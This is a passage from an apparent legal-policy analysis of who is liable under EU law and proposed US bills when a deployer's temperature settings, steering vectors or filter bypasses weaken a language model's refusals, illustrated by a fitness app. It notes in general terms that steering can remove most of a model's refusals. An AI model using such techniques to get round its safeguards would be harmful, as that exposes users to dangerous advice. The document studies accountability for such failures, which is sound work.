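A developer that knew refusals weakened at high temperatures would almost certainly have to disclose this in its instructions. Never having measured the effect would be a poor excuse, because the duty extends to what is foreseeable. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and "test your deployment" alone would hardly be complete.

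Article 26 sets out the retailer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must take appropriate measures to use the system as instructed, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it runs. If it has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and alert the developer and the authorities. It must also keep whatever automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. Those logs would help an investigator only if they recorded the temperature and any steering.

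Together, these articles make the developer's instructions legally binding. If the instructions limit the temperature to between 0 and 1.0, a retailer that chooses 1.5 has probably broken Article 26, even if nothing goes wrong. A developer could state a very narrow range to shift blame to deployers, but the duty to cover foreseeable misuse limits this tactic. A developer that allows temperatures up to 2.0 can foresee that somebody will go above 1.0.

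### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another company in three situations. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists them:

1. the company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
2. it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk; or
3. it changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

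In the third situation, the settings may be irrelevant. A company that uses an ordinary chatbot to filter applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the chatbot's temperature setting.

Once the duties move, the original developer is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help the new provider. Under amendments made in July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes". Weakened refusals seem to be one such failure mode. The developer doesn't have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The maker of a general chatbot could therefore avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms, but the maker of the hiring tool could not easily do so, because its tool was high-risk from the start.

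A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and that is made after the system goes on the market. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment.

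This definition doesn't require new model weights, so changing a setting could qualify. Schnurr considers a retailer that adjusts a hiring tool's scoring weights and lowers its shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own interface. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr leaves open whether it is a substantial modification and asks for official guidance, suggesting that it cover changes to filters, safety thresholds and system prompts. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

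The retailer's three possible changes come out differently:

- *A temperature within the documented range.* If the developer assessed that whole range, it foresaw the change, so there is no substantial modification. The retailer remains a deployer and has followed its instructions. This is the clearest of the three outcomes.
- *A temperature outside the range.* The retailer has probably breached Article 26. It becomes a provider only if the change also affects compliance, for instance because refusals become much less reliable. Regulators or courts will have to decide how large the effect must be.
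- *A steering vector.* The developer is unlikely to have planned for it. If it weakens the refusals that protect applicants, the case for a substantial modification is strong, though no court has decided such a case.

The definition depends on a change's effect, which a deployer may not know. A retailer that adds a vector to tidy up its shortlists could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

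The provider also influences the result in advance because, as Schnurr points out, it can choose how broadly to define its first assessment. If it tests temperatures up to 2.0, it stays responsible for that whole range, and its customers can adjust the setting freely within it. A narrower assessment costs less but leaves more changes for somebody else to assess. This trade-off seems reasonable for temperature, provided the customer knows where the assessed range ends.

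### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, but it does not specify when changing such a model makes a business the provider of a new one. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on this question. Under these, a "downstream modifier" becomes the provider only if its change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models. The indicative threshold is that the modifier's training compute exceeds a third of what the original developer used.

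That is a very high bar. The guidelines estimate training compute for many language models as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. One example in the guidelines is a model with 1.7 billion weights that took about 3.7 × 10^23 operations to train, a third of which is about 1.2 × 10^23. Suppose the fitness company fine-tuned this model on 10,000 coaching transcripts of 2,000 tokens each. That is 20 million tokens, and the formula gives about 2 × 10^17 operations. The company would need roughly 600,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

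Because P appears on both sides of the comparison, it cancels out. By this formula, a modifier passes the threshold only if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, whatever the model's size. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

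Changing the temperature, system prompt or filter thresholds involves no training, so it counts as zero compute. Making a steering vector by averaging activations also counts as zero for a model without systemic risk, because the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. They include more kinds of compute for models with systemic risk, but running a few hundred questions would still use a negligible amount. Even the vector that removed most of Llama-3-8B's refusals would therefore be far below the compute threshold.

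The Commission chose compute because it wanted to identify changes large enough to justify new documentation. A modifier that trains on that scale has probably used a lot of data, which matters for copyright, and may have created risks that the original developer could not foresee. Compute is a sensible proxy for those concerns but a bad one for whether a model still refuses harmful requests, because very little compute can change that behaviour a great deal.

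A regulator could try to set aside the one-third figure, since the guidelines call it only "indicative" and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* page presents the figure as the test itself and says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Under the guidelines, a developer also cannot avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards. If safeguards do not count when the Commission classifies a model, it is harder to argue that weakening a safeguard creates a new model. The Commission says it may revise its approach as the technology changes, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

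### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 13, 25 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for listed uses such as hiring in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). They will now apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*) and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

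The main reason was a shortage of technical standards telling companies how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the chapter took effect, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

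Under that chapter, a model's developer must give documentation to businesses, such as the fitness company, that intend to build the model into their own systems. A developer that publishes the model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, so the duty does not cover the small open models that such a company is most likely to steer.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also added a ban that deals directly with weakened safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and concerns AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. According to the recitals, a provider may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material without reasonable safeguards, such as refusal training and filters. The safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts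 to get round them "without significant technical modification". A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of generating the material, so accidental generation is not covered.

This is close to a rule about settings. Moving a slider the provider supplied is surely not a significant technical modification, so the provider must plan for it, though adding a vector to downloaded weights might be. The ban does not cover drug doses, but it shows that EU legislators were willing to hold a provider responsible for safeguards that fail too easily, at least for the most serious content.

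### What the Product Liability Directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The question of whether an app is a product, long argued in the United States, therefore mostly does not arise under the directive.

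One version of it may survive, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old law, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The fitness company might say that a wrong dose on a card is no different. The user would reply that the newspaper only published the advice, while the app's software generated the dose and would have refused to do so under other settings. The user's argument seems better, but the court has not yet considered it.

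A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, its instructions and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer that knows its model fails to refuse harmful requests at a permitted temperature setting may need to do more than mention the problem in the manual.

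The fitness company would count as the manufacturer of its app, even though it bought the model from someone else. As the manufacturer, it is liable for defects in the components it built in, so it could not avoid the user's claim by blaming the model. This applies whether or not it modified the model.

The developer is also liable if the model was a defective component and made the app defective. It has a defence, similar to the American component rule, if the app's defect is attributable to the app's design or to instructions the fitness company gave the developer. A developer that built a model to the company's specification could rely on those instructions. Most developers sell the same model to everyone and would have to argue that the defect is attributable to the app's design.

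A gym chain that licenses the finished app, changes its settings and offers it to members did not make the app. It becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the app outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available. The directive uses product safety law's definition of a substantial modification where one exists. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must also create a new hazard or increase the risk.

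"Control" includes changes that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. If the fitness company gives the gym chain a temperature slider, the company has arguably consented to every value on it and remains liable. Liability would clearly move to the chain only if the chain did something the company had not agreed to, such as adding its own vector.

### Proof and payment

The user must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Once the user proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused any injury typical of such a defect.

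A broader presumption helps when proof would be excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity. The user then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. This could matter a great deal in the fitness case if nobody logged the settings, because the user could still show that similar changes weakened refusals in published experiments and that the app refuses the question once an expert undoes the app's changes. The companies could rebut any of these presumptions.

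The presumption about safety rules connects the two laws. Once Article 13 applies, a court may presume that a high-risk system is defective if its developer left a known refusal failure out of the instructions. The fitness app is probably not high-risk, so this would not help its user.

If both companies are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, and national law governs how they divide the compensation between them. Neither can limit its liability to the user by contract. A court may reduce the award if the user was also at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. The user in the fitness case could therefore claim the full amount from a solvent developer, but would first have to prove that the developer's own component was defective.

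### Three settings in the fitness app

Suppose first that the company chose a temperature of 1.5 and the developer's documentation allowed up to 2.0. The company is very likely liable, since people do not expect a coaching app to recommend dangerous doses of water pills. The developer could be liable too, because a documented setting is a foreseeable use. The developer would argue that choosing 1.5 was part of the app's design. As under the American component rule, that defence looks weak if the model's refusals often fail within the documented range, though no court has tested it.

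If the documented range stopped at 1.0, the company's position would be no better. The developer's position would improve, but use outside that range does not automatically excuse the developer. A developer that hosts the model and accepts requests at 1.5 can foresee that customers will use that value, and could have blocked it. A developer whose model weights were downloaded has a stronger claim that the fault lies in the app's design, because it had no way to block the value.

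The developer's case is strongest when the company adds the steering vector to open weights, because that looks like the company's own design choice. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects, and the original maker is not.

It is unclear how far that exclusion protects a large company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid services. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market once its developer uploads it to a public repository, and under the AI Act a supply can be commercial even if it is free. A court might take the same view under the directive. It would then have to decide whether a model is defective if a formatting vector can weaken its refusals.

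The fitness company cannot excuse itself by saying that it had never heard of the effect. The directive allows a defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, and member states may limit the defence. After the papers of 2026, it will be difficult to use for steering in general, even if no one had studied the company's particular vector. The company would be better off under a negligence rule, where a court might accept that a small app maker had no reason to test.

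### When the directive takes effect

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this date, replacing "after 9 December" in the original text. The 1985 law, which does not mention software, still governs older products. If a company launches an app in 2027 on a model released in 2025, the company could therefore fall under the new rules and the model's developer under the old ones.

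Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, an injured person there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, and national courts can interpret existing law to match the directive only as far as that law's wording allows.

### What national fault law must cover

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

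Several kinds of claim still depend on the separate laws of the 27 EU countries. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A user who lost savings after following a chatbot's bad advice would need another legal basis. French law makes a person pay for any damage caused by their fault, which could include lost savings. Germany's general rule protects listed interests such as health and property, so the same claim would be harder there.

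Fault law also governs the gym chain's liability if the chain only changes the app's temperature within the permitted range. The chain has not substantially modified the app, so it is not a manufacturer, and an injured member would have to prove that it was careless. Article 26 would eventually give a court a standard for deployers of high-risk systems, but it probably doesn't cover a coaching app. The member would have to persuade a national judge that a careful gym tests a chatbot's refusals before raising its temperature. The member would also lack the presumptions that would help in a claim against the app's maker.

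## American bills that define a deployer's modification

American lawmakers have also begun to define which changes make a deployer responsible for a defective AI model. A US Senate bill, two Illinois bills and an advocacy group's model bill each propose a definition, but none is law. California has enacted a narrower law that removes one defence and leaves the courts to divide fault. The proposed definitions are similar, but a few words in each would determine who is liable when a deployer changes a setting.

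### The AI LEAD Act's two conditions

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) on September 29, 2025. The bill treats AI systems as products and lets injured people sue in federal court. A developer is liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer is also strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when supplied, including in foreseeable misuse. Much of this is ordinary product law, and Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of it to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators.

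Under the bill, a deployer makes a "substantial modification" when it deliberately changes the product and:

1. the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change when the product left its control; and
2. the change alters the product's purpose, use, function, design or manner of use from what the developer designed, tested or intended.

A change that only reduces a risk does not count, so a deployer can add a filter without taking on the developer's liability.

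"Deliberate" describes the change and not its effect. The fitness company meant to add its steering vector, so it would not matter that it didn't know the vector would weaken refusals. The bill defines "design" as the product's intended or known material characteristics, and refusing to give out drug doses seems to be one of those. A vector that removes refusals could therefore change the app's design even if, as the company could argue, its purpose is still to coach people.

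Downloaded weights leave the developer's control on a particular day, but a model that the developer runs on its own servers arguably never does. For a hosted model, a court would have to choose a date, perhaps the day the deployer first got access.

### Who stays in the lawsuit

Section 102 makes a deployer liable as if it were the developer when the deployer substantially modifies the product, or when it intentionally misuses the product contrary to its intended use and that misuse proximately causes the harm. A deployer is not liable merely because it owns or uses the product.

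Under Section 302, the court must dismiss a deployer that has done neither, on request, if the developer is a party to the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can owe everything the developer would have owed, and may then seek indemnity from the developer. Many states have a comparable rule that lets shops leave a product liability case when the manufacturer is available and solvent.

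Suppose the developer's settings page has a temperature slider that runs to 2.0, and the fitness company chooses 1.5. The developer authorised that value by offering it, so the company has not modified the product. Under Section 102, a use the developer intends is also neither a modification nor a misuse. The company can be dismissed from the case, and the injured user must seek compensation from the developer.

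The user still has to prove that the developer was careless or the model defective. A jury might decide that the model was reasonably safe at a setting of 1.5 and that the mistake was the company's failure to test a coaching app with drug questions. The user would then recover nothing under the Act, because it doesn't let users sue a deployer for carelessly choosing a permitted setting. The user might still have a claim under state negligence law, since the Act overrides state law only where the two conflict. But the company would argue that such a claim conflicts with the federal rule that released it from liability.

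A developer could try to avoid liability by declaring in its manual that the model is intended for temperatures up to 1.0. Under the bill, a product's intended use is inferred from its market only if the developer has not specified one. A company that knew of the limit and exceeded it might then be misusing the product intentionally. This argument would be weak if the developer's own temperature slider went up to 2.0, but better if the company ran downloaded weights.

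A proven modification protects the developer only from strict liability, and only for harm that the modification "solely" caused. If the fitness company's permitted temperature change and its unauthorised vector both contributed to the answer, the developer could still be strictly liable. It could also be liable for carelessness if it knew that steering weakens refusals and gave no warning.

The bill is meant to make liability more predictable because, according to its findings, uncertainty about who is liable hurts small businesses in particular. But the Act would apply to every suit filed after enactment, including suits over earlier conduct, so a developer could be liable under rules that did not exist when it released its slider. As of June 2026, the bill had five sponsors and had not advanced since it was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to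 BillTrack50 (2025). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Ordinary configuration in the Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, on July 24, 2026. Under the bill, the developer is the manufacturer and loses that status only if somebody else makes a "substantial alteration". The alteration must materially change the model's capabilities, behaviour or risk profile in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at its last update. It must also be the proximate cause of the harm.

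The Senate bill's definition depends on whether the developer anticipated the *change*, while the institute's depends on whether the developer could foresee how the change would affect the model. These tests could give different results for a model released in 2024, because its developer surely knew that people steer open models but may have had no reason to expect a JSON vector to weaken refusals. On this part of the definition alone, the institute's bill would be more favorable to the developer.

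A list of exclusions greatly narrows what counts as a substantial alteration. It excludes routine fine-tuning, "ordinary model-prompt configuration", deployment within the parameters that the developer's documentation contemplates, and any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". A system prompt is plainly ordinary configuration. Temperature isn't part of a prompt, so a deployer who changes it would rely on the exclusion for documented parameters. If the deployer downloaded the weights and no range is documented, they would need the last exclusion, which is broad enough to cover almost any steering vector.

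Under this bill, the developer must prove both the alteration and its role in causing the harm. This matters most when nobody logged the settings. The user in the fitness case might be unable to show which vector was running, but the lack of evidence would hurt the developer, which needs it to stop being treated as the manufacturer. Developers must also keep records of testing and model behaviour for six years, and a court may draw an adverse inference if any are missing. This rule is reasonable for a hosted model, but a developer whose weights run on somebody else's servers has no logs of that use to keep, and a court should not hold their absence against it.

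Being the manufacturer does not make the developer the only party that pays. If the model is defective, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause is jointly and severally liable. To divide the loss among them, a court considers:

- how far each one's contributions to the model's capabilities, configuration or deployment caused the harm;
- how far each one's decisions contributed to the defect;
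- what information each had about the model's behaviour and risks; and
- how close each one's actions were to the harm.

The fitness company chose the configuration and acted last, so it could bear a large share of the responsibility even though its changes were not substantial alterations. If the developer had measured the weakened refusals and not disclosed the results, the company's best argument would be that it lacked this information.

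The Senate bill also uses the phrase "jointly and severally liable", but it makes each company liable only for the portion of harm that its own conduct caused. If a jury attributed 70% of a $100,000 loss to the deployer, the user could apparently collect no more than $30,000 from the developer. Under the institute's bill, the user could collect the full sum from either company.

### Re-testing after a configuration change

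The institute's bill lists factors that help a court decide whether a model is defective. They include whether refusals and output filters are reasonably robust against foreseeable workarounds, whether the developer documented the model's "intended operational envelope" in a form deployers can use, and whether the developer re-tested the model after a "change in deployment configuration".

This clause seems to come closer than anything else in these texts to requiring a refusal test when someone changes a setting. But re-testing is only one item on a non-exclusive list, and a court could find a model sound without it or defective despite it. The clause also concerns testing by the developer, so it fits the developer's own hosted service better than a change that a deployer makes privately on its own server, which the developer cannot re-test. A court would have to weigh a deployer's failure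 to test either when it considers the safety protocols of others in the chain or when it divides the loss.

In *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the Future of Life Institute mainly argues that only developers control training and safety mechanisms, yet their contracts shift liability to smaller businesses that can do little to test or fix a model. The argument is persuasive about training but too broad about testing, because a deployer that runs its own model can test the model's refusals and repair its own steering vector.

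The bill's reach is less clear than its summary suggests. Under the bill, a company can qualify as a frontier developer by meeting the compute threshold, but one can also qualify by developing, maintaining or controlling a model with certain dangerous capabilities, whatever its size. The summary limits coverage to frontier models trained with 10^26 operations. The summary's message to startups is that liability falls only on frontier developers, but it also lists deployers among those who can be jointly liable.

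The difference could decide whether the fitness company's model is covered. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Llama-3.1-8B, took about 7 × 10^23 operations by the formula in the EU guidelines, which is less than a hundredth of the threshold. If the model nevertheless met the capability test, the company that runs and maintains it might itself count as a frontier developer, which the institute presumably did not intend.

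A model bill has no force until a state enacts it. The institute also offers a harsher one, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), which would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes by treating frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, for which even perfect care is no defence.

### Contracts that shift the loss back

Joint liability protects a deployer only if the developer can't recover the money afterwards. Suppose the fitness company had agreed to standard terms requiring it to reimburse the developer for any claim about its app. The user could collect from the developer, and the developer could then recover that money from the company, however a jury had divided the fault between them.

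The institute's bill makes such clauses void if they benefit a frontier developer. A developer may still promise to indemnify its customers. The bill also does not change the rules on contribution, so a deployer that caused half the harm would still owe half. Unusually, the ban covers agreements made after the harm, so if a deployer tried to settle a case by taking over the developer's share, its promise might be unenforceable.

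The AI LEAD Act is less direct. It bars a developer from using a contract with a deployer to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes the ban in nearly the same words and does not mention indemnities in the developer's favour. Such an indemnity determines who finally bears the loss without reducing what the user can collect, so a developer could argue that it limits nobody's liability. The Illinois bills contain no rule on contracts between developers and deployers.

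Two large companies might sensibly agree that the deployer will carry the risk of its own settings in return for a lower price, but the complete ban in the institute's bill would prevent this. A ban that covered only small deployers, or only indemnities for the developer's own fault, would address the problem of standard terms and still allow such agreements.

### The undefined change in Illinois

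Two Senate bills in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3590 (*Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, 2026) and SB 3502 (*Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, 2026), have the same operative text. Under both, a deployer is liable as a developer if it makes a "material and substantial change" to the product, or if it intentionally misuses the product contrary to an express warranty and so causes the harm.

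Neither bill defines a material and substantial change. A steering vector takes little engineering and leaves every weight untouched, yet it can remove most of a model's refusals. A court would probably call the change minor if it looked at the engineering, but not if it looked at the effect. Both bills exempt uses that the developer intends, which should protect a deployer that stays within the range of a developer's slider.

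A business with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users is not a "deployer", so a 15-person company with a million users would be outside the deployer rules. But a business of any size counts as a developer if it "substantially modifies" a system for others to use. A company that uses an open-source system without substantially modifying it is not a developer. Whether the rules cover a small fitness company that uses an open-weights model therefore depends on the meaning of "substantially modifies", which the bill does not define.

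The Senate bill lists a developer's possible failings with an "or" before the last, so any one is enough to make the developer liable. The Illinois bills use "and" instead, making a developer liable "only if" the plaintiff establishes careless design, inadequate warnings and a broken warranty. Under a literal reading, the fitness app's user would lose unless the developer had also broken a warranty. Later provisions deal with each kind of claim separately, so a court would probably read the list as alternatives, but a defendant would certainly argue for the literal reading.

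The bills reward testing. A court must presume that a product is not defective if the deployer has documented tests that follow industry best practice and has met other conditions, such as mitigating and disclosing foreseeable risks. The plaintiff can rebut this presumption. The deployer also pays less if it proves that a developer's violation caused part of the harm. A company that had tested the model's refusals after raising the temperature would therefore have a better defence and better evidence against the developer.

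In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ventura's historic AI protection package heard in committee* (2026), Senator Rachel Ventura, who sponsors SB 3502, argued for setting guardrails "before it's too late". The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026) and *Bill Status for SB 3590* (2026) show that both bills went to a subcommittee on AI and social media on February 18, 2026. Chambers reports that they remained active until a third-reading deadline that spring, after a similar House bill had stalled. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different AI bill, SB 315, which the Daily Herald describes as increasing transparency and accountability requirements for the largest models.

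Under a rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a frontier developer that published safety and transparency documents would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes an opponent, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, as saying that 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question described a general exemption, broader than the bill's, so the figure probably overstates opposition to the bill. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026.

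### California bars one excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system, but it does not define modification. It bars them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill became law on October 13, 2025, after a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 recorded in LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

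The law was mostly a precaution, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant that had used the defence successfully. It cites Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence of causation and other parties' fault. The committee replied that defendants could still present such evidence. Legislators then amended the text in September 2025, and the law now expressly preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

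TechNet also argued that the bill would create strict liability. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives an example that suggests otherwise, in which a company skips safety tests on its navigation software and a self-driving vehicle hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian must still prove a duty, a breach, causation and damage, and the company may argue that the vehicle's maker should have fitted a manual override. But TechNet was right that the bill gives courts no method for dividing fault among several companies.

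In the fitness case, neither company could blame the model's independence, but the developer could still blame the vector, and the deployer could blame the permitted temperature. Random sampling makes responsibility harder to assign. If the app answers a dangerous question once in a thousand tries, the company might call the answer bad luck that nobody caused. A court should probably admit that rate as evidence of how foreseeable the answer was, but reject the conclusion that no one is responsible.

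### Three changes under three definitions

The table applies the three proposed definitions to the fitness company's changes and to a filter, which it could switch off or get round.

| Change | AI LEAD Act | Institute's model bill | Illinois bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 1.5 on a slider that runs to 2.0 | Not a modification, because the developer authorised it | Not an alteration if the documentation allows it | Probably exempt as an intended use |
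| JSON vector added to downloaded weights | Disputed: depends on the licence and what the developer anticipated | Probably not an alteration, because releasing weights enables steering | Disputed: the key phrase has no definition |
| Filter switched off with the developer's own control | Not a modification | Not an alteration if the documentation allows it | Probably exempt as an intended use |
| Filter bypassed by rewriting the software | Probably a modification, unless the developer anticipated it | Probably not an alteration, because the model itself is unchanged | Probably a material and substantial change |

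When a deployer changes the temperature setting, all three bills leave the developer open to liability and differ mainly in how they treat the deployer. The Senate bill releases the deployer from the case, while the institute's bill keeps it in the case and makes it liable for its share of the damages.

The bills differ most in how they treat steering vectors. An open licence that lets users modify a model could count as authorising every steering vector, in which case the deployer would never be liable as a developer under the Senate bill. A court might instead require authorisation of the particular kind of change. Even then, the developer has to show that it did not anticipate steering, and each new paper on steering makes that harder for models it releases later.

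Whether bypassing a filter counts as a modification depends on what each text regulates. The Senate bill covers an AI *system*, which can include a filter, while the institute's definition covers changes to a *model*. Bypassing a separate filter does not change the model, so under that definition the developer might remain the manufacturer even if the deployer had lied to it. The developer would then have to argue that its model was not defective, or that the deployer should bear nearly all the loss.

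### Locked settings and withdrawn weights

A developer that stays liable for every setting it offers has an obvious reason to offer fewer. Critics of earlier AI bills predicted a similar effect on open models. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* argued in 2024 that California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, would hold developers liable for other people's harmful modifications and so lead them to keep models closed. MLex reported the complaint that open-source developers can't control what customers do with their technology. Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* warned that New York's RAISE Act would encourage developers to "lock up their work".

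In the debate over SB 1047, the Institute for Law & AI argued that strict liability only makes developers pay for harm they cause, so building a model that creates more value than harm should still be profitable. This argument applies much less well to a developer that gives weights away than to one that sells access. A developer that sells access can raise its price to cover claims, but one that gives weights away faces the lawsuits while other people receive most of the value.

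The charge is strongest against the institute's bill, which treats a developer as a manufacturer if it released the weights behind a harmful deployment. Such a developer can't lock a setting on someone else's server, so its surest protection is to withhold the weights. The user would still have to prove that the model was defective. A court could assign most of the loss to the deployer, but the developer might have to pay all of it first.

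Locking the settings of a hosted model does less damage. Some developers had already removed the temperature setting from their newest models without any such law, and a deployer that needs more variety can choose another model. A developer also gains little from locking the settings if its model is reasonably safe at all of them, because under the Senate bill the user has to prove carelessness, a broken promise or a defect.

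## Five allocation rules applied to one deployment

The cases, European laws and American bills offer five different answers to who should pay when a setting weakens a model's refusals:

1. *The exposure rule.* The developer answers for every setting it exposes to customers. The AI LEAD Act comes close to this, because it treats any value the developer authorised as part of the developer's product.
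2. *The choice rule.* The deployer answers for every setting it chooses. New York's rule on altered machines and the cloud industry's shared responsibility model both point this way.
3. *The range rule.* The developer answers for values inside a range it has tested and documented, and the deployer answers for values outside it. The EU AI Act's provisions on instructions and substantial modification work roughly like this.
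4. *The warning rule.* The developer answers until it gives the deployer a warning specific to the setting, and the deployer answers after that. This adapts the California defence in *Webb*.
5. *The joint rule.* Both companies are liable to the victim in full and then divide the loss between them by fault, as in the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

Under the first four rules, a company that "answers for" a setting pays for the harm even if it was careful. Colorado has enacted the half of the joint rule that divides fault, but only for claims under the state's discrimination law that result from automated decisions. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the law divides fault between developers and deployers and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

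### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists judge a liability rule by adding the cost of precautions to the cost of the harm that still happens. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that, on efficiency grounds alone, accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the costs should fall on whoever can most cheaply pay the right party to act. With a hosted model, the developer is probably the one who can do so, because it can change its prices and terms for every customer at once, while a small deployer would have to negotiate with a much larger company. With downloaded weights, the developer and deployer may not know of each other.

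This test has a limit, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out in a footnote. It assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone, so that only the cheaper one should bother. Often the best result needs some care from both. If the developer spends x on precautions and the deployer spends y, the aim is to minimise

x + y + p(x, y)h

where p is the probability of an accident, which falls as either company spends more, and h is the harm it does. Shavell's two parties are an injurer and a victim, but the formula fits two companies equally well if the victim can do little.

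If either the developer or the deployer always pays for all the harm, the other does best by taking no precautions, which for the deployer means setting y to zero. Shavell shows that fault-based rules can get both parties to take care, because each expects the other to be careful and knows it will bear the loss if it alone is careless. But courts then have to know how each party's precautions affect the risk, which is difficult.

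### The deployment in numbers

Suppose a deployer uses a hosted model at a temperature of 2.0 and each month receives 1,000 requests that the model would refuse under greedy decoding. At the average rates Howard and colleagues measured, the model would not refuse up to 81 of those requests. With gated decoding, which checks for a greedy refusal before sampling a reply, that number would be up to 17. Both numbers are upper bounds on harmful answers, because some of the replies are garbled and some of the requests were harmless.

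Every dollar figure in the example is invented, and all of them are monthly. Each lost refusal does $50 of harm.

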